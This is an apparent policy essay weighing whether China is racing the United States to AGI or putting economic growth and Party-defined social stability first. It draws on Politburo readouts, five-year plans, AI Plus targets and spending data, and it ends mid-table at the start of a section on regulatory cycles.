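# China's Priorities of Social Stability and Economic Growth, and the Prospects for US–China Agreements on AI

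## What the race account predicts about China

The United States and China dominate artificial intelligence. American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI follow closely, often with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The two governments compete over AI but have begun to discuss its dangers. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of managing shared risks while competing for supremacy, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews.

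How far US–China talks on AI can go depends partly on what the Chinese leadership wants from the technology. According to the pure race account, China and the United States both put being first in advanced AI above all else, and each will press on whatever the other does. If so, any agreement between them would impose no real limits, or one of them would cheat. According to the rival priorities account, Beijing's AI choices serve economic growth and social stability first, so it would accept some limits. The two accounts lead to different forecasts, which can be checked against what Beijing does.

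### The argument for a race

The race account bases its prediction about China on a claim about the technology. Several leading firms aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and some expect superintelligence, far beyond human ability, soon afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever first builds such a system can overpower everyone else. Its holders reason that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, progress compounds and a small lead grows. The leader then applies its better systems to weapons, cyberattacks and factory production, until it can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. All this assumes that the leader keeps control of what it has built. If every step holds, coming second is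 close to losing a war, so no government would sign a limit that raised its odds of coming second.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument most forcefully in June 2024, in the section of *Situational Awareness* titled *The Free World Must Prevail*. He compares the advantage superintelligence would give to that of the coalition in the Gulf War, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast take-off. He also explains how China could keep up. It could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considers good enough, it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has, and its spies could steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded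 American laboratories. He considers a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it will also want to get it first.

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley share this conclusion. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A year later it urged lawmakers to keep the country ahead in quantum technology and AI, arguing that whoever leads will control the encryption of the digital economy (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among those who say that democracies must reach AGI before China. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International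 Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a less warlike version in TechCentral.ie's *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington*. He sees "a prisoner's dilemma at two levels", in which neither individual laboratories nor individual countries can risk slowing down while they fear that their rivals will not.

Most of this is American opinion about China, and statements by Chinese leaders are better evidence. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, builds his case on a June 2024 address in which Xi told scientists to fight on the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground" of global competition, according to TechCentral.ie. But Xi's speech, as Williams describes it, was about innovation in general. Williams also says that Xi expects the new technologies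 to keep growth high and to protect the Party against "economic storms". If Xi wants to win the contest for these reasons, his statement fits the priorities account as well.

### The argument that Beijing has other priorities

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue the opposite in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near and consider present methods promising but probably inadequate. The top leaders have not made AGI a national target. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and they think the state is focusing on adoption through schemes such as AI Plus, the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services. They argue that American companies are racing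 each other to AGI and pointing to China to justify themselves.

Several writers make that last charge. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces the story through newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* says the Commission's 2024 recommendation rested on "threadbare evidence". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), who writes from Peking University, argues that officials and firms in both China and the United States use race talk to fend off regulation. This evidence bears on the speakers' motives, but it doesn't settle whether they are wrong, since a firm can profit from a true warning.

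China's behaviour is a better guide. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing, and that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence. Chinese firms publish the parameters of their best models, which would be an odd thing to do with a war-winning secret. (It is a less odd thing to do from second place, where giving a model away wins users and goodwill abroad, so this evidence is weaker than it first looks.)

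Chinese AI firms fit the priorities account less well than the state does. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers mostly compete on things other than AGI, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, are exceptions. Their companies are two of the most important in Chinese AI. Prensa Libre's *Xi Jinping y Donald Trump buscan una IA segura* reported that two days before Xi arrived in Washington in September 2026, Alibaba announced that it was working on a model of up to 10 trillion parameters.

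Other critics dispute the technological premise. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that rivals can copy whatever the leader builds. It says the gap between the most capable American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. A critique in Lawfare adds that AI knowledge leaks, so a country that runs ahead may also speed up its competitors. A believer in the dominance doctrine can reply that gaps have closed so far because people do the research, and that the doctrine is about what happens when they no longer do. Past gaps can't refute that claim, but a permanent lead would be a break with the record.

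The two camps disagree less about China's recent past than their tone suggests. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote about what would follow "if and when" the Party woke up to AGI, and did not claim that Beijing was already racing to build it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race takes hold. The dispute is over whether growth and order would still come first if Xi came to believe that AGI was a few years off. Aschenbrenner allows in Situational Awareness that the Party might see AI as a threat and smother it with regulation, though he "wouldn't count on it". Evidence for the priorities account therefore goes out of date, and observations from 2025 about what Chinese advisers believed may no longer hold after a year of rapid progress.

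### Why growth and order matter to the Party

The Chinese Communist Party does not face competitive national elections. Political scientists usually attribute a large part of its claim to rule to performance legitimacy, which rests on delivering income, order and national strength, alongside ideology and the Party's history as the founder of the state. Economic growth of nearly 10% a year made the performance claim easy to make for three decades after the reforms of 1978. Official growth has since dropped to around 5%, and a long property slump has hurt household wealth and local governments' land revenues.

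Ageing makes the problem harder. China's population has been falling since 2022, and more than a fifth of its people are over 60, so fewer workers have to support more pensioners. If incomes are to keep rising, each worker must produce more, which is the clearest reason for the leadership to want AI in factories and offices. Youth unemployment is the other worry. The National Bureau of Statistics put unemployment among urban 16-to-24-year-olds at 21.3% in June 2023, then stopped publishing the figure for some months and resumed with a series that excludes students, which suggests that the government was concerned about jobless graduates.

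Xi's statements rank these concerns, as Manoj Kewalramani, a China scholar at the Takshashila Institution in India, explained in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Kewalramani, 2024). In the Party's security doctrine, political security is the "fundamental task" and economic security the foundation, while military, technological, cultural and social security are pillars. At the 2022 Party Congress, Xi called social stability "a prerequisite" for a strong and prosperous China. The Party also asks officials for a "dynamic balance between development and security". Kewalramani observes that this formula gives no guidance on how to put security first without stifling development, and he regards the tension as unresolved.

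Beijing's priorities of growth and stability do not by themselves show that it will sign an agreement on AI, because each gives it reasons for and against one. A deal with Washington might bring steady trade and access to foreign chips, which would help growth, but Beijing also has reason to refuse any limit that slows AI's spread through the economy. Fear of disorder gives it reason to restrain systems that could put people out of work or escape their operators' control, but also to want better tools for watching the population.

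People often confuse two meanings of "stability". Social stability, as the Party uses the phrase, is the absence of unrest and of organised challenge to its rule. It is a domestic matter, and the Party maintains it through censorship and policing as much as through jobs. Strategic stability is a term from nuclear arms control for a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. In May 2026 the American and Chinese governments adopted the term in a looser sense, to mean a predictable relationship between them. An American negotiator who hears Chinese officials connect AI with stability may think the officials are offering arms control when they mean rules on what chatbots may say about the Party. A measure can also help one kind of stability and hurt the other. Foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, for example, would make the relationship more predictable but would also let outsiders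 look into systems that the Party uses to keep order.

### Who decides, and whose words count

The Party has final authority. Its Politburo of about two dozen senior leaders and the smaller Standing Committee above it set the direction, and Xi heads both. The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, which is about the highest level of attention a policy subject can get. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns that direction into programmes. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces most of the rules for online content and generative AI. It is also the office of a Party commission, so it is responsible for political control as well as consumer protection. Economic planners at the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology care about investment, computing capacity and factories. The armed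 forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, and not to the cabinet, so a promise from economic officials or diplomats doesn't automatically cover military AI.

These bodies want different things. Kewalramani describes officials at each level interpreting Xi's directives in light of their own circumstances and aims. This can lead to abrupt changes in policy, and he gives the 2021 electricity crisis as an example. Local governments supplied two thirds of China's public money for science and technology in 2022, according to Williams, so a city's new AI fund may reflect its mayor's ambitions more than the Politburo's. The head of state security is partly describing his ministry's job when he calls AI a battleground.

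Official readouts of leaders' meetings and the multi-year plans deserve the most weight as evidence of what the leadership wants, because officials across the country have to act on them. Binding rules come next, then ministry guidance, which a ministry can quietly drop. State media rank below these. They show what the Party wants people to hear, and the Party often lets them be harsher than its diplomats. Next are think-tank scholars, who may have influence with the leadership or may be guessing like everyone else. Statements made for foreigners come last. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang, 2026), published in Beijing Review, a state magazine with a foreign readership, is good evidence of how Beijing would like to look. In it, Liang asks whether the leading powers can compete without rivalry hardening into "permanent confrontation".

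A speaker's rank and audience can suggest different weights for the same statement. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI should stay "under human control", as Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reported. No speaker ranks higher, but he was speaking to Americans. His 2024 address to Chinese scientists, with its battlefield language, is probably a better guide to what he tells his own officials to do. A piece such as Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) is the weakest kind of evidence, because it documents only a line in state media. In it, a Russian state outlet relays Chinese experts from the Global Times, a Party tabloid, who claim that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China.

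Conduct that requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence than any of these. Suppose an observer gives each account a 50% chance, and Beijing then makes a speech about responsible AI. A government bent on winning would give such a speech perhaps 80% of the time, since it sacrifices nothing and might make a rival less wary. A government with other priorities would give it 95% of the time. The speech therefore raises the probability of the priorities account only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. Now suppose instead that Beijing holds back a profitable AI product for months on safety grounds, which a racing government would do 10% of the time and a government with other priorities 40% of the time. The probability then rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, evidence is stronger when one kind of government is much more likely to produce it than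 the other. Acts that require a sacrifice usually meet this test, but they may not if they also serve a purpose that both kinds of government share.

### Five tests and a third possibility

China might limit its own AI and still refuse the agreements that matter most, a possibility that the contrast between racing and restraint leaves out. Chen Yixin has defined political security as the security of the state's "power, system, and ideology", in Kewalramani's rendering, and the Party claims "absolute leadership" over all security work. If that is what stability means to Beijing, concern for it would make Beijing strict with its own AI companies and hostile to foreign inspectors. That hostility matters because ambitious proposals tend to stall over verification, the means by which one side checks that the other keeps its word. For Rendall and colleagues, a key issue is whether states would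 accept the monitoring that a limit on superintelligence needs. To Washington, restraint that outsiders cannot check looks much like cheating, so the result could resemble a race even though Beijing's motive was different.

Some kinds of conduct can help to tell these possibilities apart better than others. Heavy spending on AI is consistent with all of them, so the more useful measure is the share that goes to a push for AGI. Rules that slow China's own laboratories are better evidence, because a government in an all-out race has little reason to write or keep them. Chip purchases are harder to interpret. The five-year plan for 2026–30 puts technological self-reliance at the centre of economic strategy, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting*. A government that turns away American chips may be giving up speed for secure supply, or it may be racing on a longer horizon with chips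 that nobody can cut off. The content of agreements matters more than their number, because a racing government gives up very little by agreeing to an alert line.

Beijing's reaction to calls for a slowdown has probably received more attention than it deserves. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a coordinated global slowdown and, in the same essay, continued limits on chip exports to China. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, which cites a Guardian report. In the same report Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Selina Xu, who directs China research in former Google chief Eric Schmidt's office, has heard Chinese policymakers say that the Americans are already slowing them down, according to Prensa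 Libre. Any country that was behind and under export controls would reject those terms, whether or not it was racing. An offer of equal limits, with relief from the chip controls, would be a much better test of whether China is racing.

| Matter | Pure race account | Priorities account | Stability as Party control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier spending | The state pours money into a few huge projects aimed at AGI, at the expense of other uses | Most public effort goes to spreading AI through the economy; firms carry much of the frontier work | Money favours systems that the Party can supervise, including tools for surveillance |
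| Rules that cost speed | Few, and regulators drop them once they slow the leading laboratories | Regulators tighten when AI threatens jobs or order and loosen when growth weakens | Strict on political content and organisation, laxer on dangers that don't touch the Party |
| Chip purchases | China buys every advanced foreign chip it can get | China forgoes some chips to protect domestic makers and secure supply | China refuses chips that might give foreigners access or let them track use |
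| Agreements signed | Only those that cost nothing or bind the rival more | Narrow deals that cut risk or steady trade, and some real limits if both sides bear them | Dialogues, alerts and declarations, with no foreign inspectors |
| Reaction to calls for a slowdown | Refusal on any terms, or acceptance followed by cheating | Refusal of a freeze that locks in the American lead; interest in equal limits | Limits at home by Beijing's own decision; refusal of outside checks |

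## What the leadership says it wants from AI, and what it funds

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo heard a lecture on AI from Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, and then a speech by Xi. The state news agency published a summary the next day. Such summaries are among the few sources for what Xi himself thinks about AI.

### Reading the Politburo readout

According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Party staff choose the expert for a study session, can spend months preparing the lecture with him and may hold three dress rehearsals. The leader uses the session to settle and spread a view he already holds, and ministries sometimes quote him in later policies. The only earlier session on AI took place in October 2018. Much of the language is stock phrasing, so the changes Xi made between 2018 and 2025 are more informative than what he repeated.

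Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports Xi's remarks in six paragraphs. He first called AI a strategic technology and told officials to face "disparities" head-on, which amounts to admitting that China is behind. He then asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, high-end chips and foundational software, so that China could "win superiority". Next he discussed the use of AI in industry, where he thinks China is strong because of its data, factories and huge market. The fourth paragraph covers money, procurement and training, the fifth covers risk, and the last covers international cooperation.

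The order of subjects in the speech is a poor measure of how much Xi cares about each, since such speeches usually cover development first and risk later. The title is better evidence, and it lists self-reliance first, then a strong orientation toward applications, then "orderly development". According to ChinaTalk, Xi used similar phrases in 2018 about serving practical needs, but far less prominently.

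Foreign readers can easily misread some of the terms. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety from accidents and security against enemies. Xi also used "controllable" in two senses. "Autonomously controllable" hardware can't be cut off by a foreign government, while "controllable" AI stays within the limits people set for it, which in China include political limits. Georgetown University's translators render one phrase as "win superiority", while the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* has "win the advantage", which sounds much less like a race.

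DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, hosted a *Forum* on the session, where specialists drew different conclusions from the same text. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society took the passage on chips as a response to American controls and concluded that, for Xi, it was "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke thought Beijing expected to win through adoption rather than by reaching AGI first. Helen Toner of Georgetown was struck that Xi did not mention large language models, reasoning models, AGI or superintelligence, and that the lecturer he chose was known for computer vision, which is not a booming part of the field.

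Loke's reading fits the title better. Triolo is right that Xi badly wants Chinese chips, but a country can want its own chips to protect itself from sanctions, whatever it thinks about AGI. In the readout, Xi also doesn't mention the United States, the armed forces or jobs. These omissions don't prove much, because a readout is a short public summary of a closed meeting. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, consider it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems.

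Xi called the risks "unprecedented", which no Chinese leader had done before according to Wagner and Zhou, and he asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Such systems would improve the chances of at least a modest agreement with Washington, because a government that can detect AI accidents at home can report them through an incident channel. His remarks on cooperation are less promising. He described AI as an "international public good" and offered help to poorer countries, but did not mention limits agreed between the leading powers. ChinaTalk suspects that he wants common rules mainly so that Chinese AI can spread abroad without a backlash. If so, Beijing's interest in growth leads it toward standards that open markets, which are quite different from a limit on training.

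### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 plan

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) comes closest of all China's major AI policies to what the pure race account predicts. It seeks a "first-mover advantage" and sets targets for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also gives domestic reasons for developing AI: the slowing economy needs a new source of growth, and the ageing society needs better services. The plan calls AI "irreplaceable" for social stability because it could track the public's mood and give officials early warning. A few lines later, it lists social stability among the things AI might harm, along with employment and privacy.

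The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, covers the years to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 references to AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. In Euclera's English translation, AI first appears in a part on technological self-reliance, where the planners promise AI chips, software, new model designs and research on interpretability, meaning methods for seeing how a model reaches its results. Two further chapters cover computing power, algorithms and data, and then the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, welfare and government. The planners want feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters, a cautious commitment compared with what American companies are already building. According to the IEA's *15th Five Year Plan* (2026), they also want total research spending to grow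 by more than 7%.

The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes wide use of AI, rather than frontier innovation alone, as the plan's main aim. Chorzempa agrees that wide use is central but finds the plan's tone surprisingly similar to that of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both governments describe AI as decisive for strategic competition and want to speed up nearly everything, and the Chinese planners write of storming "heavily fortified positions". Triolo attributes the harder tone to American policy, since Chinese officials wrote the previous plan before Washington imposed its broad chip controls. On his account, China's apparent wish to race is partly a wish never to depend on American suppliers again.

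In October 2026 the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines that qualify this enthusiasm. They repeated the aim of breakthroughs in AI and core technologies but warned officials against bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into new sectors, according to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). Officials must answer for major losses caused by their blind investment. This threat makes local officials cautious, whereas a government that thought the contest would be over in three years would probably accept some waste for the sake of speed. The warning does not refute the race account, however, because a racing government would also dislike waste.

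### What the AI Plus targets measure

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the August document that sets out AI Plus, names six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The cabinet wants "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered the age of an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

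The State Council set these targets for devices and agents, though people often describe them as putting AI into 90% of the economy. Its "smart terminals" include phones, computers, cars and wearables, so a country could get a long way toward 90% just by replacing its old phones. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, by Arcesati for the Berlin think tank MERICS, treats the percentages as aspirations meant to guide where officials and firms put their efforts.

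Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, doubts that AI Plus will succeed. It is modelled on Internet Plus, a 2010s programme in which Beijing set a goal and local governments and private investors supplied the money. That worked for mobile payments and food delivery, where the technology was ready and companies only needed capital to grow. A hospital adopting AI, by contrast, needs months or years of work on its own procedures and records before it gains anything. Singer also reported that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade. His funding argument has since weakened, because by March 2026 the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and several chip designers had raised money on the stock market, as Triolo noted.

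In a newer figure for factories, Wei Wei, a senior official at the industry ministry, put AI adoption among major manufacturers at over 30%, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) applies the figure to firms "above the designated size", a category that excludes the smallest firms. Neither report explains how much AI a firm must use to count, so a factory with one camera that spots scratches on car doors may well count the same as a factory run entirely by AI. Local officials and managers also know that Beijing wants to see high adoption, which may encourage them to overstate it.

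Adoption rates are weak evidence of productivity because they don't show how much of a firm's work uses AI. Suppose that 30% of manufacturers, all of equal size, use AI in tasks that make up 10% of their work, and that AI saves 20% of the labour in those tasks. The saving across all manufacturing is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.6%. If adoption triples to 90% and nothing else changes, the saving is 1.8%. If adoption stays at 30% but those firms use AI in 40% of their work, the saving is 2.4%. That is four times the saving in the first case, at the same official adoption rate. Arcesati suggests output per worker in each industry as a better measure. Beijing may therefore hit its adoption targets and still not get the growth it wants, which would give it more reason to protect deployment from any international rule that slowed it further.

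The AI Plus plan covers public order as well as economic growth. Its section on governance calls for more AI in public security, early warning and the policing of cyberspace. These uses make Beijing more reluctant to admit foreign inspectors, but they may also make officials want AI that reliably does what they ask, which Americans who worry about losing control of AI want too.

### Where the money goes

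According to Wei, China's core AI industry is now worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $179 billion, and has over 6,600 firms. In August 2026, China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) had already given 1.2 trillion yuan as an institute's estimate for 2025, up 40% from the year before. The industry has passed the State Council's 2017 target of 1 trillion yuan by 2030. For AI-related industries as a whole, the 2017 target was 10 trillion yuan by 2030, and China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan* gives the same figure for the new plan. Statisticians decide what counts as "core" or "related", so these totals are better for tracking official ambition than for measuring AI.

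Even taken at face value, 1.2 trillion yuan is less than 1% of an economy of roughly 140 trillion, and about a quarter of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026. Brookings put the four companies' announced AI spending for that year at $650 billion. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their capital spending at about $725 billion (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). In China, Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years, and later spoke of spending more. There is no reliable current count of total computing capacity, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiled a partial dataset of large AI clusters and found about three quarters of the computing power in the United States and 15% in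 China.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI firms | $184 billion from state-guided funds, 2000–2023 (enikos.gr, citing the New York Times) | $285 billion of private funding in 2025 alone (same report) |
| Spending plans of leading companies | Alibaba: at least $53 billion over three years | Four largest spenders: about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware) |
| Share of known AI supercomputing power, 2025 | 15% (Pilz and colleagues) | About 75% (Pilz and colleagues) |
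| Use of cloud computing | About 28% (DigiChina) | About 60% (same forum) |

These comparisons somewhat overstate the gap, though no plausible correction would close it. Investment totals leave out some of the Chinese state's support. According to the New York Times report relayed by enikos.gr, one technology park outside Beijing gives firms free computing worth tens of millions of dollars, and in 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars in further financing. Charles Sun of Yale describes reports of subsidies that cut power bills by up to half for some data centres using Chinese AI chips. Chinese banks had also lent small and medium-sized technology firms 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, though only part of that went to AI.

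The state's choice of what to fund is more informative than the totals. Chips are probably the biggest item. Arcesati, citing Bloomberg, reports that the government was planning up to 500 billion yuan in extra chip subsidies. Much of the rest goes to data centres, training data, pilot sites and help for companies that adopt AI. The industry ministry wants the national AI fund to draw in private capital. Companies bear most of the cost of frontier models, roughly as the priorities account predicts.

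Low spending does not show that Beijing has low ambitions, however, because China cannot easily buy or make as many advanced chips as the Americans use. Even a government that wanted to race would spend less than American companies do. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that the state can do little more to speed up chip-making, which is now an engineering problem, and has turned to getting more out of the chips it has. Local governments had built data centres with little regard for demand or power supply, and many agencies still run scattered machines of their own. The new plan gives the central government back control over where computing capacity goes. Budgets cannot show whether Beijing would spend far more on frontier models if it had the chips, and its decisions on buying foreign chips are a better test.

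### Whether Beijing is aiming at AGI

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, said that the AI Plus document mentions neither AGI nor chips. He added that the government understands the importance of both but puts more weight on adoption. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* has the transcript. Gong is right about AGI but wrong about chips, because the State Council promised support for "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" and for ultra-large computing cluster technology. His account leaves out self-reliance and makes the policy sound gentler to a foreign audience than it is.

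The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, takes almost the opposite view. It argues that AGI has become a top priority and that the central government treats frontier research and wide deployment as parts of one strategy. In its account, the 2017 plan already included research on general AI, and in 2020 Beijing's city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed an institute dedicated to it. The city published measures for reaching AGI in 2023, Anhui province followed with a three-year programme, and Shanghai added its own in April 2025. The foundation also describes the AI Plus targets as "AGI-linked".

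Much of this depends on the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese translation of AGI. It literally means general-purpose AI, and officials also use it for ordinary models that do many tasks. When the industry ministry asked for "general large models" in June 2025, Jamestown took it as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. But a later policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls for three to five general-purpose large models for use in factories, and these are evidently not AGI. The competitions that Jamestown cites from Inner Mongolia and Anhui were also about applications.

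The foundation's case is weakest on AI Plus. If documents that mention AGI and documents that omit it both count as evidence that Beijing wants it, the latter because agents are close to AGI, then no document could count against the claim. The local institutes and programmes are better evidence because they show public money going to people who do want to build AGI, though many of these efforts come from city governments competing to attract firms.

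Jamestown's argument gained support after publication, when the plan of March 2026 became the first major national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). In a list that also covers agents and robots, the planners commit to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Beijing's city government had used nearly the same words in 2023, so a local aim has moved up to national policy, much as Jamestown would expect. Under brain science, the planners also want a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The researcher Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina forum, gives the new language less weight. She points out that the government's work report for 2026, which sets the tasks for the year, doesn't mention AGI. On her reading, the leadership considers AGI worth exploring over several years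 and would rather get economic use out of other AI in the meantime.

Brookings describes several races at once instead of choosing between the two sides. Chinese companies compete to make models cheaper to run, to win users around the world and to put AI into cars, phones and robots. This fits what the executives at Davos said. Yutong Zhang, president of the model developer Moonshot AI, claimed her company had matched comparable frontier laboratories with 1% of their resources. Dowson Tong of Tencent said customers want different models for different jobs and a good return on what they spend. But as Brookings recognises, some of this is necessity, since a company short of chips has to be efficient whatever its goal. Alibaba's Eddie Wu, who has plenty of money to spend, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

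Brookings's view is closest to the evidence, but the state and the companies differ. The central government supports AGI research as one of many priorities and has not organised its spending around it. Some of the most important companies want to go much further, and officials let them try. Beijing could give up AGI in an agreement with Washington more easily than if it were its main technological goal. But AGI is now in the five-year plan, and Beijing would be reluctant to sign away an option that its best companies think is valuable, especially while American companies keep theirs.

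### Why a close second place may be enough

Economic growth depends less on when a country gets a model than on how it uses it. If AI adds one percentage point a year to China's growth, staying six months behind the leader would make China about 0.5% poorer at any given time, a loss of 700 billion yuan a year. Matching the spending of the four American companies would cost almost 5 trillion yuan, about 3.5% of China's output. China would not save all of that by following, because it would still have to pay for data centres to serve its users. But even if only a fifth of the American spending goes towards gaining the lead, the lead would cost 0.7% of output and be worth 0.5%. These estimates are rough and leave out the military value of a lead, but they show how a government could care a great deal about AI and still be content with second place.

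Chinese laboratories can follow the leading ones cheaply because they read the same papers and can try methods already known to work, without paying for all the failed experiments. Some also train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing so on a large scale. Brookings thinks this explains only part of their success, because they have also published innovations of their own. They also give models away, which helps adoption at home because a factory or hospital can run one without paying for a licence.

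The lag is hard to measure. The Asia Society estimated it at two or three months. Brookings reported that DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, nearly matched the complex reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about four months old. More recent scores suggest that American models have kept a clear lead. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis's page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model in its comparison, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Nobody can reliably convert the twelve-point gap into months, and test scores are weak evidence of whether a model is good enough for a Chinese factory.

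Being second would become much worse if AI progress sped up. If the usefulness of the best models doubles every year, a follower six months behind has models about 71% as useful as the leader's, which is enough for most offices. If AI takes over AI research and usefulness doubles every two months, the same lag leaves the follower with models only 12.5% as useful. Believers in the dominance doctrine have this second situation in mind. The follower would also suffer if American companies stopped selling their best models and used them only in-house, because it could no longer test or distil them. In cyberwarfare, a short lag may matter more than in business, since an attacker needs only one hole that the defender hasn't found.

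A limit on the largest training runs would do little harm to AI Plus, which mostly needs good, cheap models in large numbers. A ban on publishing open-weight models, or a licence requirement for every deployment, would hurt the programme directly. If Beijing thought AI progress was about to speed up, however, it would find it hard to accept a limit that let American companies keep a large lead, because it would be agreeing to stay behind just as the gap became dangerous. If Chinese leaders come to expect this, the first signs will probably be a mention of AGI in the annual work report, a huge state computing cluster reserved for one or two laboratories, and Chinese companies no longer giving away their best models.

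## When Beijing has tightened or loosened its AI rules

Beijing's rules for its own companies show its priorities better than its budgets do, because the chip shortage distorts its spending. China has written far more rules for AI products than the US federal government has, and it has been much stricter in some years than in others.

### Carnegie's account of the cycle

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, trace these swings to how strong China's leaders believe the economy is and how far they believe the country has caught up in AI. The leaders tighten control over technology companies when they feel secure on both counts, and loosen it when they feel weak because they need the growth and the technology.

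| Period | Economy | How Beijing saw its position in AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth around 6.5% a year; Chinese AI start-ups took 48% of the world's equity funding for the field in 2017 | Behind, and catching up | Plans and subsidies, with hardly any regulation |
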